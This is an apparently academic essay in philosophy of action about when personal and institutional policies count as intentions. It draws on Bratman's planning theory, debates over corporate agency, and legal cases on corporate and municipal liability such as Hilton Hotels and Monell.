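A person's conduct can fit her policy even when the policy doesn't control it. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the sirens. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, calls this successful self-management but not self-governance, because the ropes prevented Ulysses from governing himself when the sirens called. A driver could install a device that stops the engine from starting until she buckles up. Buying it would be some evidence of a policy, since it makes sure that she wears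 a belt. But once she has it, we can learn little from her perfect record about whether the policy controls her conduct. We would learn more by watching her in a car without the device.

### Policies about what matters

Some policies are about how to deliberate. The driver might decide to give no weight to being late when she chooses how fast to drive. She still has to choose a speed, taking into account the weather and the traffic. Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, a critical discussion of Bratman's later work, gives the example of a recruitment committee. Before deciding whom to hire, the committee decides to give a great deal of weight to an applicant's area, to use affirmative action considerations as a tie-breaker, and to ignore rank.

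Bratman uses policies of this kind to explain what it is to value something. A person may judge that opera, gardening and chess are all good but give only gardening a role in her decisions. In the basic case, she values gardening if she has a policy of treating it as a justification in the reasoning that moves her to act.

He then connects valuing to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's question about where a person stands when her attitudes conflict. Suppose the driver is stuck behind a tractor and feels a strong urge to overtake on a bend. The urge is hers in the sense that nobody else has it, but she may disown it. A further desire not to act on the urge is not enough to explain this, because we would still need to explain why that desire represents her view any better than the urge does. Adding a third desire only raises the question again, and imagining a little person in her head who chooses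 between them does not help either.

Bratman's answer relies on a broadly Lockean view, on which psychological connections make someone the same person from one year to the next. He counts intentions among those connections. A policy of giving no weight to lateness links the driver's decisions this year with her decisions next year, whereas the urge to overtake will be gone in a minute. He concludes that her policies do more than the urge to establish where she stands.

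Millgram worries that a policy can organize someone's reasoning without really being her own. Judgments about what is good often leave several policies open, just as they leave a driver to San Francisco free to take either of two highways, so people often adopt a policy partly because they need one. He describes universities whose honor codes require faculty to presume that students haven't cheated. A professor may follow this policy in every inference she makes about a student's case, and be unwilling to change it, yet remain sure that the student cheated. The example is a serious problem for the idea that her policies show where she stands, but less of a problem for the idea that policies are intentions, because she does intend to treat the student as honest even though she doesn't believe he is.

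### When the driver leaves the belt off

Suppose a traffic camera photographs the driver without her seat belt. We can't tell from the photograph whether she still has her policy, because several explanations are possible.

A driver with a policy of wearing her seat belt may leave it off to move a burning car. That is an exception, so she has nothing to regret, and she will buckle up on her next ordinary trip without making a new decision. But if she finds a new emergency every morning, we should start to doubt that she has the policy.

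She may instead have forgotten her seat belt because her child was screaming in the back. In that case she breached her policy without knowing it. If she notices at the next traffic light and reaches for the belt, that is good evidence that she still has the policy. One lapse hardly counts against the policy's control over her conduct, but forgetting on half of her trips would.

A knowing breach is harder to interpret. Perhaps she noticed the loose belt and drove on because she couldn't be bothered. The policy failed to control her conduct on that trip, so we look at the other parts of the test. If she still refuses to borrow the van without belts, hasn't reopened the question, and is annoyed with herself afterwards, she probably still has the policy. She probably no longer has it if she does the same thing every day without regret.

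Or she may have revised the policy last week and now wear a belt only on roads outside her village. She would then still have a policy, and the photographed trip may comply with it. Bratman describes a law student who switches from criminal law to tort law but keeps the larger plan of earning a law degree. If the student has conclusive reason to switch, sticking with criminal law would be mere stubbornness. The driver may likewise keep a broader policy of looking after her safety while changing the part about belts, though she needs good reasons for that change.

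Finally, she may have abandoned the policy, either deliberately or by gradually letting it lapse. She might still tell people that she always buckles up, much as a dead letter stays on the books after people stop following it.

All five drivers look the same in the photograph, so we have to find out what they did before and after it was taken. With an organization we would also have to ask whose departure from the policy it was, since the person who ignores it may not be the one who set it.

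### The second glass of wine

Schwenkler (2024) sorts departures in a similar way in *How Temptation Works*. He imagines deciding to finish a section of a paper before he teaches at noon and then failing to do it. He sets aside cases in which he deals with a family emergency, loses electrical power, forgets, or works hard but doesn't finish. He focuses on cases in which he gives in to temptation, which he argues can happen in two ways.

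Bratman's diner illustrates the more familiar case. She has a policy of drinking one glass of wine at dinner, because a second makes it harder to work afterwards. When the waiter comes round with the bottle, she decides that the policy was too strict and drops it. The philosopher Richard Holton, whose definition Schwenkler adopts, would call this weakness of will. On his view, a weak-willed person gives up her decisions too easily, but it isn't weak to change one's mind for a good reason.

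Schwenkler's other kind of temptation leads someone to break a resolution that she still holds. On the morning in his example, he answers emails, gets coffee, reads a chapter for inspiration and reformats his bibliography. With twenty minutes left before class, he has added only a paragraph and a footnote. He never decides not to write, and he can think of all these things as compatible with getting the writing done because he hasn't decided exactly what he has to be doing at 9:20. The diner does something similar if she still holds her one-glass policy but tells herself that topping up a half-full glass doesn't count as a second.

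The first diner should avoid reopening the question at the table, but the second never reopened it and needs to think harder about what her policy requires. A seat-belt policy leaves less room for this sort of excuse, because the belt is either fastened or it isn't. Even so, the driver can tell herself that moving the car round the corner isn't really driving. If her policy were to "drive carefully", she could excuse far more.

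Schwenkler thinks that Bratman and Holton both overlook this kind of temptation because they concentrate on decisions that specify exactly what to do. In the wine case, Bratman instead asks how it can be rational for the diner to refuse the second glass if, at that moment, she values drinking it more than refusing it. Having a policy doesn't by itself make her refusal rational, because giving a policy priority over a clear present preference would normally be "policy worship", by analogy with the rule worship that J. J. C. Smart criticized in ethics.

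His first answer is that her preference for a second glass concerns only this dinner, while her policy organizes her conduct over many dinners and so has the better claim to establish where she stands. His second answer appeals to regret. People who plan have some reason to stick with their earlier intentions, but a present preference normally outweighs it. The diner, however, knows that she will regret the second glass and will be glad if she refuses it. Someone who makes plans identifies with how she will see things later, so this knowledge undermines her present preference. The second answer works only if she is right that she would regret the glass.

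### Do intentions have norms of their own?

Tenenbaum, in *Minimalism about Intention*, denies that intentions for the future create any rational requirements of their own. He thinks all such requirements come from what a person is already doing or from her judgments about what she should do. If she judges that she should be in Paris in November and can't get there without buying tickets in October, she is already required to buy them, whether or not she also intends to go.

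He treats policies as ordinary actions that extend over a long time. On this view, the driver is engaged in wearing seat belts much as someone might be engaged in fixing a car. Cutting out her seat belts would be incoherent in the same way as pouring acid into the engine while trying to fix the car, and explaining why doesn't require a special norm for intentions.

Tenenbaum tests whether intentions add anything by looking at the period between deciding and acting. Suppose a man thinks several holiday destinations would be equally good, settles on Paris, and waits for his pay cheque before buying a ticket. Before payday, he switches to another destination for no reason. He has lost nothing, and he thinks the new destination is just as good. Tenenbaum finds that no sound requirement to persist with an intention would make this switch irrational.

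The seat-belt policy is a poor test of this claim because the driver thinks belts are safer. If she drops the policy on Sunday night for no reason, she goes against her own judgment, and Tenenbaum can criticize that too. The tyre checks are a better test. She chose the first of the month but could just as well have chosen the fifteenth, so it is hard to see what is wrong with switching. But if she keeps switching, she may never check the tyres at all.

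Bratman discusses a more serious case of switching, Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and fighting with the Free French. He decides to stay, then changes his mind and decides to fight, though he thinks neither value outweighs the other. Each choice fits something he values, so he governs himself at each time. But Bratman thinks he governs himself less well over time than if he had stuck with his first choice. He admits that we can't establish this just by saying that plans function to settle things, because a critic can reply that they have this function only while the planner judges that the reasons strongly favour the plan. He therefore compares following through on a plan to acting with other people. If the young man sticks to his decision, he acts "together" with his earlier self. This comparison helps explain why following through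 might matter to us, but it doesn't show that everyone who switches is irrational.

We don't need to settle this dispute to decide whether the driver's policy is an intention. Tenenbaum accepts that intentions for the future can play a role in a rational person's life. Even if the driver's policy is a long action, she can still treat the matter as settled, rule out the van without belts and look for another one.

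Another doubt concerns the purposes of planning. Cullity and Gerrans (2004) explain in *Agency and policy* how the planning theory derives its norms from two purposes, extending deliberation into the future and helping people coordinate. Bratman replied to the article the same year in *Three forms of agential commitment*. If the norms depend on those two purposes, they might seem to lose their force when a policy serves neither. A retired driver might have all morning to think before each trip, and her seat belt might matter to nobody else's plans. It isn't obvious that she would be making a mistake if she decided about the belt afresh every day.

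A defender of the planning theory can agree that this driver doesn't need a seat-belt policy, and that she doesn't have one if she really does decide afresh every day. The norms apply to her other plans, and they can be worth following in general even if they bring no benefit in a particular case. Organizations can't do without policies nearly as easily, because many people who never meet have to rely on the same decisions. That gives an organization good reason to have policies, though whether they amount to institutional intentions also depends on the procedures that produced them.

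## A university's admissions policy: intentions that come from procedures

A driver can adopt a seat-belt policy by making up her mind. A university's admissions policy usually comes from a committee whose members want different things. Suppose five people have to decide how much weight to give applicants' test scores, with school grades making up the rest. They favour 0, 10, 20, 45 and 50 per cent. The committee's rules tell each member to submit a figure and make the average the policy, so the university adopts a weight of 25 per cent, which nobody proposed. (Most committees would haggle instead of averaging, but haggling can also end at a figure that nobody wanted.)

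The weight given to tests affects who gets in. Ana has 90 for her tests and 70 for her grades, while Ben has 60 and 78. With tests counting for a quarter, Ana's total is 75 and Ben's is 73.5, so the university gives Ana the last place. Ben would have beaten her at any weight below about 21 per cent, and three of the five members who made the policy would have picked him because they wanted a weight below that.

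In "The Intentions of a Group" (2017) and his book *Shared and Institutional Agency* (2022), Bratman argues that the result of a procedure like this can be an intention of the institution. Stanford University's short summary of the book lists universities among the organizations the book covers, along with small businesses, city councils and democratic states. Bratman starts from the plans of individuals and builds up to the institution in stages.

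### From one member's plans to the university's

Each committee member has her own plans. One intends to be at Thursday's meeting, so she turns down a lunch and reads the papers on Wednesday night. But five people with plans like hers might merely happen to be in the same room. Bratman thinks they need a shared intention to set the weight *together*, and he builds this shared intention out of their individual intentions.

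In *Massively Shared Agency*, the legal philosopher Shapiro (2011) explains the conditions with a couple cooking dinner. Each must intend that they cook dinner, and must intend this to happen partly through the other's intention. Otherwise one of them could satisfy the intention by grabbing the other's hands and chopping vegetables with them. Their detailed plans must also fit together. If one means to deglaze the pan with water and the other secretly uses wine, they end up with dinner, but not in a way that both planned. All of this must also be common knowledge between them. The committee can meet these conditions even though its members disagree about tests, because what they share is the intention to set a weight together. If the chair secretly altered two of the figures before averaging them, the committee would end up with a weight, but not in the way its members had all planned.

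David Velleman objected that an intention is supposed to settle a matter, and one person can't settle what several people will do. Bratman answers that each person can be confident that the others will go along if she does, and that they won't go ahead without her. This is plausible for five people around a table, but Shapiro doubts that it works for a large organization, where most employees don't know who the others are and few are indispensable.

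Bratman agrees that a whole university doesn't share an intention in this way. Roth (2023) explains in the book review *Michael E. Bratman, Shared and Institutional Agency* that Bratman thinks of institutions as modular. Members of the admissions committee may share one intention and members of the chemistry department another, without the two groups sharing any. Bratman uses rules to connect these groups.

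Bratman takes his account of rules from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A social rule has an external side, a regular pattern of behaviour, and an internal side: people treat the pattern as a standard and criticize themselves and others for departing from it. If the chair announced a weight without collecting the members' figures, the members would object. Bratman explains the internal side by saying that the members have a policy of conforming to the pattern. On this view, their criticism amounts to a demand for consistency, since a member who breaks the rule acts against her own intention. This holds even if the rule is a bad one, and Bratman accepts that an institution with such rules may be morally bankrupt.

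Not everyone under a rule needs to have this policy. Bratman distinguishes a kernel of people committed to the rule from a penumbra of people who go along with it for other reasons, such as convenience or keeping their jobs. For the averaging rule, the kernel may be the committee and the deans who appointed it. An employee who reads applications and thinks the system is stupid is in the penumbra.

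Some social rules specify how to settle questions, including who decides and what happens when two bodies disagree. Bratman calls these rules of procedure. The averaging rule is one of them, and it produced the weight of 25 per cent.

Brown (2025), in *Bratman on institutional agency*, reports that Bratman counts an output as the institution's intention once it meets two further conditions. It must be consistent with the institution's other outputs, unless an authorized rule deals with the conflict. It must also tend to shape later thought and action in the relevant ways, which requires that people don't disagree too much about means or relevant facts, unless something compensates for their disagreement. Suppose half of the university's file readers take "test score" to mean the raw mark, the other half take it to mean the applicant's percentile, and nobody notices. It is then doubtful that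 the university has one policy about tests.

### No matching intention and no single mind

*Shared Intention, Organized Institutions* (Bratman 2021) argues that an institutional intention requires neither a corresponding shared intention nor "a dense, holistic institutional subject". The committee's members don't need to share an intention to set the weight at 25 per cent, because they share an intention to set it by their procedure. They had this intention before they knew what the figure would be. The member who wanted 0 can spend the year campaigning against 25 per cent, as long as she doesn't falsify the results. Brown adds that institutional intentions, unlike the couple's intention to cook, can survive changes of personnel and can involve people who don't know what the intended outcome is.

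Suppose all five members retire and a new committee keeps the rule. Bratman thinks an institution persists through connections between overlapping groups of people and their similar rules, much as he thinks a person persists through psychological connections. Roth points out that the new members never shared an intention with the old ones, so they may be coping with an inherited institution more than taking part in it. Roth's point seems right about a newcomer who finds the figure in a handbook and leaves it alone, but less convincing about people who adopt the same procedure themselves and hold each other to it.

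Bratman uses "dense, holistic subject" to mean something with a rich and coherent set of attitudes. Davidson thought that we can attribute an attitude to someone only as part of such a set. If Ana's teacher intends to give her extra lessons, he presumably believes that she has an exam coming and wants her to pass. A university may have no comparable beliefs and wants behind its policy. Brown reports Bratman's example of a medical supply company that intends to send supplies to a certain country. Some of its people want to reduce suffering, while others care about promises to donors, legal requirements or support for the local government. The company needn't decide which of these is *its* reason. In the same way, one committee member may value tests because they expose generous grading and another because they please the trustees, and the university can give tests that weight without choosing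 between these reasons. The attitudes that make sense of the policy belong to various people and don't form a single point of view.

Philip Pettit and Christian List ask for more unity than this. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) describes three judges who must order a retrial if the earlier trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the appellant to confess. Judge A accepts only the complaint about evidence, Judge B accepts only the complaint about the confession, and Judge C rejects both. Two of the three therefore favour a retrial, but a majority rejects each ground for it. The court will order a retrial if it votes on the conclusion and refuse it if it votes on the grounds. Pettit and List argue that a group that has to stand by consistent reasons over time can't simply add up its members' opinions and must form judgments of its own.

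Bratman can accept that results depend on procedures. If the committee had taken the middle figure instead of the average, the weight would have been 20 per cent and Ben would have had the place. Bratman denies only that the university must develop a coherent outlook of its own before it can intend anything. Pettit and List may be right that a body such as a court, which has to publish its reasons, needs such an outlook, but an admissions committee that publishes only a number can do without one.

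### Testing the policy

The driver had a policy if she treated the matter as settled, ruled out conflicting options, looked for means, resisted reopening the question and normally acted on it. The admissions policy can already pass most of this test the day after the vote. File readers don't ask how much tests should count. When the athletics department proposes a scheme that ignores scores, the registrar rejects it because it conflicts with the policy. A statistician starts working out how to put results from two different exams on one scale. The member who wanted tests to count for nothing can't reopen the question on her own, because the rules allow a new vote only once a year.

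We can tell whether the policy controls conduct only once the university makes its offers. The policy meets this criterion too if the offers follow the formula and a reader who forgot the test scores has to redo her files. If the offers depend on donations instead, the committee has written a policy that has little effect on admissions.

The driver both settles the question and has to find a car with belts, but at the university these jobs fall to different people. Suppose the statistician resigns and nobody else takes on the problem of the two exams. The university then has a policy and no means of carrying it out. Yet perhaps no individual is being irrational, since the committee has finished its work and nobody has asked the readers to do anything about scales. An organization can therefore have an incoherent plan because of a gap between people's jobs. Rules of procedure can prevent this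 if they also make someone responsible for finding the means.

### Staff who don't care

Many of the people who apply the policy may not care about it, but Shapiro argues that people can still act together intentionally in such cases. In his example, Abel offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do as he tells them. He has Baker scrape the old paint off Abel's house and Charlie put on the new. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting. Baker says he doesn't care, since he will be paid anyway. Baker intends to scrape, but he doesn't intend that the two of them paint the house. Still, if Charlie changes his mind and finishes, they will have painted it together intentionally. Shapiro thinks the same of a programmer at Microsoft who works for his pay and doesn't care whether the new operating system succeeds.

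Shapiro explains such cases by a shared plan instead of a shared intention. A group shares a plan when somebody designed it at least partly so that the members could carry out an activity by following it, and most of them accept it. Members who accept the plan must be committed to doing their own parts and letting others do theirs, but they don't have to want the activity to succeed or know the whole plan. A file reader who enters the scores correctly and leaves the final offers to her colleagues accepts the university's plan in this sense, even if she thinks tests are worthless.

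An indifferent reader mainly helps by making the offers follow the formula. She helps much less where the policy has a gap. Suppose an exam board changes its marking scale in February. A reader who cared how much tests count would notice that the new marks distort the results, but an indifferent one may just type them in, as Baker might go on scraping after Charlie has left. Shapiro therefore says that uncommitted participants probably need detailed guidance, and that an organization may also need to monitor them and give someone authority to resolve conflicts. A university with indifferent readers can still have an admissions policy, but it needs more detailed instructions and somebody else to watch for problems.

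People who hold official positions can be indifferent too. When a bank manager stamps a loan application "Approved", the stamp takes effect whatever he was thinking, because other people accept rules that make it count as approval. Shapiro also mentions legislators who vote for a bill in the hope of defeating it. If a committee member wanted 40 per cent but submitted 50 to pull up the average, her 50 would still count, just as the bribed executive's vote did at Gulf.

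Shapiro's account raises the question of how much Bratman's committed kernel contributes. In one of Shapiro's cases, a parent asks the children to pick up their toys but doesn't insist. Each child does so to please the parent, hoping the others won't, and they clean the room together although nobody intended that they would. Roth likewise asks why Bratman doesn't drop shared intention and explain everyone's cooperation the way he explains the penumbra's. The change of marking scale suggests part of an answer. A procedure that has to last for years needs some people who will repair it when it goes wrong and object when the chair skips it. This is a good reason to want committed people in an organization, but it doesn't show that their intentions have to interlock like those of the couple in the kitchen.

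### The objection that only minds can intend

Manuel Velasquez (1983), in *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do*, denies that a corporation can intend anything. He holds that responsibility for a deliberate act belongs to whoever formed the intention and carried it out by moving a body under their direct control. A corporation, he argues, has no mind to form intentions and no body of its own, so its acts originate in its human members. He adds that blaming and punishing a corporation means punishing its members, some of whom may be innocent.

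Nishimoto describes a later version of the argument, which Velasquez published with David Rönnegard in 2017. It relies on Searle's distinction between intrinsic and "as-if" intentionality, where intentionality is the property of being about something. A thirsty person's desire for a drink is intrinsic. When we say that a company intends to collect a debt, we may be using a metaphor, making a prediction, or telling people to treat the company as though it had that intention. Velasquez reads French's appeal to the corporate decision structure as an instruction of this last kind. Following the instruction may be sensible, but it doesn't give the company a mental state.

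Bratman doesn't claim that a university has a mind. According to Nishimoto, he argues in the 2017 paper that a group's intention is neither a mental state nor an intention that its members share. His dispute with Velasquez is therefore over whether only minds can have intentions. Roth has a similar doubt. A state's role may distinguish intentions from other states within a person's mind without being enough to make something outside any mind an intention. Bratman replies that institutional intentions are a distinct kind of intention.

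Functionalists, who identify mental states by what they do, have offered further replies. Weaver (1998), in *Corporations as Intentional Systems*, uses Daniel Dennett's view that something has beliefs and intentions if we can predict its behaviour by interpreting it as having them. On this view, corporations are in many important ways indistinguishable from humans. An applicant can predict the university's offers by assuming that it intends to count tests for a quarter. But Rönnegard and Velasquez regard such attributions as "as-if", so Weaver's argument is unlikely to persuade them. Bratman can also explain why the prediction works, by citing the plans of the people who run admissions.

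Pettit's example of the judges supports a different reply. If the court votes separately on each ground for a retrial, it refuses a retrial that two of its three judges favour, so its refusal can't be shorthand for what most of them think. Likewise, the university's choice of Ana isn't shorthand for what most of the committee would have chosen. This is a good argument against reducing an institution's position to a majority opinion, but it doesn't show that the position belongs to a mind.

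Morrison and Mota, in *A Theory of Organizational Purpose*, argue that organizations exist to maintain intentions that individuals couldn't. Someone who intends to build an airport over 40 years will have trouble persuading investors and cement suppliers to rely on her, because she may die or retire before it is finished. An organization's intentions can last long enough, and they call its long-lived beliefs and intentions its "corporate mind". A doctor who disagrees with her hospital about birth control serves the hospital's purpose by acting as if she had loaded its mind into her own. The admissions reader who thinks tests are worthless does something similar when she applies the formula. But Morrison and Mota also say that intentionality always derives from people's mental states, so Velasquez could accept their account of what organizations are for and still call the university's intention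 "as-if".

Nishimoto thinks neither side can win by repeating its intuitions, and defends a functionalist view based on Robert Brandom's philosophy of language. On this view, to intend something is to make a commitment that others can hold you to. Someone who says that she will go to the park has to be ready to explain why, and her friends can complain if she doesn't go. A university that publishes how much weight it gives test scores makes a similar commitment to its applicants. Nishimoto argues that this justifies talk of corporate intentions under certain conditions, though it brings problems of its own.

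An applicant can predict the university's offers equally well whichever side is right. The dispute matters more for moral blame, which was Velasquez's subject from the start. A policy can function as an intention without making the university able to feel guilt, or to suffer punishment that doesn't fall on its staff and students.

### Is there anything besides the members?

Kirk Ludwig thinks we can explain what institutions do without supposing that they are agents over and above their members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* presents his view that what the US Supreme Court does at a given time is just what its justices at that time do. The Court could have had different justices, but this doesn't show that it is more than its justices, because "the Supreme Court" is a description, like "the President", which could have picked out different people. Roth adds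 that Ludwig treats the people who act for an institution as proxies, so that all its members are agents of whatever it does.

Ludwig's view can accommodate Ana's place. He could say that the committee members intended to abide by the average, and that this explains the offer even if most of them would have preferred Ben. Bratman also builds institutions out of people's attitudes, so he can't refute Ludwig by pointing to something beyond those attitudes. His advantage is in describing how they fit together. The committee intends to follow its procedure, the statistician to fix the scales, and the reader to get through her files. These intentions have different contents, and they keep tests at a quarter of the weight only in combination. Bratman's modular account also doesn't require us to count a chemistry professor who has never heard of the weight as an agent of Ana's admission, which would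 be odd.

### What was the university's reason?

Brown, by contrast, thinks institutions really are agents and objects that Bratman's account is too thin to explain how. Bratman counts an institution as accepting a claim if its procedures favour the claim, and as believing it if the acceptance is closely tied to the evidence. But he doesn't explain what an institution's evidence is. It can't be whatever the institution allows into its procedures, since an oil company could exclude well-supported facts about climate change and let in fringe theories. It also can't be everything any member knows. A department would then have evidence of sexual harassment as soon as it happened, because the harasser and the victim know about it, even if neither had told anyone and the department had excellent complaints procedures.

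Suppose one member of the admissions committee has read a study showing that admissions tests predict very little, and keeps it to herself. It seems wrong to say that the university had this evidence. But if she had circulated the study and the chair had refused to put it on the agenda, it would seem wrong to say that the university lacked it.

Brown raises a similar problem about reasons. Two companies may adopt the same green policy, one for the sake of the environment and the other to attract customers, and only the first deserves praise for it. Bratman allows a procedure's output to include an aim, as in a decision to send medical supplies *in order to* reduce suffering. Brown replies that an oil company could resolve to reduce its activity in a river delta in order to protect birds when it really wants to impress green investors. It might even make sure the birds benefit, because the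 investors are checking.

We can't find the institution's reason by counting its members' reasons either. If 70 per cent of them must share a reason, it is hard to say why 69 per cent wouldn't be enough. The members may also have different good reasons. Brown takes an example from Jennifer Lackey in which sixty museum guards justifiably believe that a colleague is planning a theft. Twenty suspect Albert, twenty suspect Bernard and twenty suspect Cecil. The group's belief seems justified, although there is no single reason that most of the guards share. Brown concludes that we would do better to explore attributing plans directly to institutions, without constructing them from individuals' plans.

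Bratman's partial answer is that the university can intend to give tests a quarter of the weight without having a reason of its own. He regards this as an advantage, because people who disagree about reasons can still run an institution together. But if Ben suspects the aim was to favour children from rich families, he won't be satisfied to hear that the university had no reason.

A functionalist could investigate the university's reasons by asking what would make it change its policy. Similarly, we could ask whether the oil company would go back into the delta if its investors stopped checking on the birds. Brown's way of distinguishing the two green companies suggests this approach, since one of them has a record of accepting lower returns for environmental goals. Suppose the university says it gives weight to test scores to find talented students from weak schools. If the committee learned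 that this weight excluded those students while raising the university's rank in league tables, and kept it anyway, we would have good reason to doubt the stated aim. This approach makes institutional reasons easier to find, but it adds to Bratman's account as Brown describes it. It also doesn't solve the problem about evidence, which would require a standard for what the committee *ought* to have considered. We can't get that standard from the committee's rules or from what its members happen to know.

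### What the members must be able to do

Bratman builds institutional intentions out of human ones, so he must assume several things about the people involved. Committee members must be able to form plans and keep them between meetings. Some of them must treat the procedure as a standard and object when someone departs from it. The people who carry out the policy must understand it in roughly the same way, or have a way to make up for the differences. Together, they must also supply the beliefs and reasons that the university may lack. Those who don't care about the policy need another motive to follow it, such as their wages.

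These demands don't apply equally to everyone. The spreadsheet that calculates Ana's total meets none of them and still applies the policy correctly. An indifferent reader needs only to understand her instructions and have some reason to follow them. The people in the kernel are harder to replace. If the university replaced them with a device that averaged the figures but had no plans and never objected to a skipped vote, the university would still get a number each year. But it would no longer have a rule of procedure in Hart's sense, so on Bratman's account the number would not be the university's intention. If AI agents took the committee's seats, we would have to find out whether they have plans of their own and hold one another to the procedure. We couldn't learn this just by checking that the offers follow the formula.

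## A hotel buyer who ignored company policy: whose departure it is

A hotel's purchasing agent in Portland, Oregon, broke company policy because he was angry, though he knew the policy and his superiors had twice told him to follow it. He did the reverse of a file reader who applies the university's admissions formula despite thinking test scores are worthless. A jury convicted the company despite its policy, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (1972).

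Despite the name of the case, the company that appealed was Western International Hotels. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Greater Portland Convention Association, Inc*, a parallel civil suit, lists Hilton and Western as separate defendants.

### The threat

Hotels, restaurants, suppliers and other businesses in Portland had set up an association to bring conventions to the city. It asked members for fixed contributions, which for suppliers were one per cent of their sales to member hotels. To help the association collect, the hotels agreed to favour suppliers who paid and to buy less from those who didn't. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids competitors to join in putting this sort of pressure on suppliers, even if nobody can show that it affected prices.

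Western's president testified that company policy did not allow a hotel manager to make purchases depend on a supplier's contribution to a local association. The manager of the Portland hotel and his assistant testified that the hotel chose suppliers only on price, quality and service. They had also twice told the purchasing agent to take no part in the boycott. The agent confirmed this, but admitted that he had still threatened a supplier with the loss of the hotel's business unless it paid. He blamed anger and "personal pique" towards the supplier's representative.

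If this testimony was true, Western was in the same position as the kitchenware shop whose clerk turns away a valid return because he dislikes the customer. The trial judge nevertheless told the jury that a corporation is responsible for what its agents do within the scope of their employment, even if they act against its stated policies and their actual instructions. Western objected unsuccessfully to the part about policies and instructions.

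### Scope of employment

The trial judge defined the scope of employment as what an agent does on the corporation's behalf in his general line of work, including whatever outsiders could reasonably assume he has the authority to do. The purchasing agent bought all the hotel's supplies and had complete authority to choose the suppliers, so a supplier had good reason to take his threat seriously. The same threat from the night porter would probably have fallen outside the scope of his employment. By looking at the agent's job rather than the company's charter, the judges avoided Danley's conclusion that a company can never act illegally.

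An agent must also be trying to benefit the company. The judges mention this requirement only in a footnote and don't explain how they reconciled it with the agent's explanation that he threatened the supplier out of spite. If he had demanded cash for himself in return for the hotel's orders, he would not have been acting for the hotel, and someone acting out of spite isn't obviously acting for it either. Perhaps the jurors didn't believe him, or thought he had mixed motives, since a supplier who gave in would be helping to pay for conventions that filled the hotel's rooms.

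The Ninth Circuit gave several reasons for holding Western liable despite its policy. Congress had aimed the Sherman Act mainly at businesses, and for most offences under it a prosecutor doesn't have to prove a specific intent. In a large company with many layers of delegation, the individuals responsible are hard to identify. Owners press managers for profits and managers press their staff, so the staff are unlikely to take seriously a general instruction to obey antitrust law. The company also keeps the profits from a violation, so punishing individual employees does little to deter the next one. If the company can be guilty, its owners and managers have a strong reason to make sure employees comply.

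These reasons are mostly about deterrence, and they would apply even if everyone senior at Western had sincerely opposed the boycott. Some don't fit the case very well. For example, nobody had trouble identifying who threatened the supplier, because he admitted it.

The judges came closer to criticizing Western's own conduct when they said it could not clear itself by giving general instructions without trying to enforce them "by means commensurate with the obvious risks". The risk was obvious because one man chose all the suppliers. This remark seems to allow a defence for a company that has supervised its staff properly, but the general rule the judges stated just before it makes no such exception.

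### Policies and customs of a city

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Monell v. Department of Social Services of the City of New York* (1978) makes cities liable on a narrower basis. Women who worked for the city's Department of Social Services and its Board of Education sued over an official policy that forced pregnant employees to take unpaid leave before they medically needed it. They said the citywide policy made them leave after the fifth month of pregnancy unless a city physician and the head of their agency allowed them up to two more months. A supervisor who sent a woman home under this policy was following the city's instructions, unlike the purchasing agent in Portland.

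The women relied on a federal statute of 1871, now called Section 1983. It allows people to sue any "person" who uses the authority of state law or custom to violate their federal rights, or who causes someone else to violate them. The justices held that a city counts as a person under the statute, but that it is liable only for injuries that its own policy or custom causes, not merely because it employs the wrongdoer. They pointed out that the statute makes one party liable for another's act if the first party caused it, and they thought that employing someone was not enough to cause what that person did.

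The justices considered the argument that employers would prevent more accidents if they had to pay for them, which resembles the Ninth Circuit's argument about deterrence, but rejected it because of the statute's history. In 1871, Congress had turned down a proposal, defended on similar grounds, to make towns pay for damage by rioters even where a town had done everything it could to stop them. The two courts therefore disagreed less about what organizations are than about what Congress had wanted from two different statutes.

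A policy in this sense can be an ordinance, a regulation or a decision by officials authorized to speak for the city. Quoting an earlier case, the justices said that a custom can count without formal approval if officials' practices are "so permanent and well settled" that they have the force of law.

Suppose New York's handbook had said that pregnant employees could work for as long as they were able, but for ten years department heads had sent all of them home in the sixth month. Payroll had stopped their wages without asking for a doctor's letter, and new supervisors had learned the practice from old ones. An employee would be foolish to rely on the handbook when planning her finances, and the city could hardly defend itself by producing it in court. The U.S. Supreme Court also quoted Justice Felix Frankfurter, who called entrenched official practices "often tougher and truer law than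 the dead words of the written text". A single supervisor who sent two women home against the handbook would not have created a custom, but the justices did not specify how long or widespread a practice has to be.

After the women sued, the city changed its policy so that nobody had to take leave while she was medically able to work. They no longer needed a court order against the old policy, but they could still claim back pay for the wages they had already lost.

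### Whose act and whose intention

We attribute an act to an organization when we count something a person did as something the organization did. We attribute an intention to it when we claim that it had settled on doing that thing. The rule in the hotel case attributes only an act. The purchasing agent's threat to the supplier counted as Western's threat, and nobody had to prove that Western had meant him to make it.

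The judges did say that the hotels "intended" to restrain competition, but they put the word in quotation marks and meant that the restraint was a necessary and direct consequence of the hotels' scheme. In this sense, the man who pumps poisoned water into a house would intend to poison the people inside just because he knows that he will. The judges also described the exclusion of suppliers who didn't pay as the *object* of the agreement. This is a better reason to call it intended, because the hotels used the threat of exclusion to collect money. But it concerns what the hotels had agreed to do, and leaves open whether Western intended what its agent did in anger.

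The rule for cities comes closer to attributing an intention. If a city's written policy is to send pregnant employees home after the fifth month, then whoever proves that this policy caused a woman's loss has also proved that the city had settled on sending her home. It doesn't follow that the city intended to violate the Constitution, just as Hamlet didn't intentionally kill Polonius. A custom is weaker evidence of intention, because people may keep up a practice from habit without treating it as a standard. A court can hold a city liable for the injury either way. (Australian criminal law goes further, and lets prosecutors use a company's "corporate culture" to prove its intention.)

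We can therefore infer very little about Western's policy from its conviction. The jurors could have believed all of the president's testimony and still found the company guilty. Perhaps Western had the policy, and either its agent breached it or the company itself failed to act on it. Or perhaps the talk of price, quality and service was for show, and Western's real policy was to support the boycott.

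### Collective weakness of will

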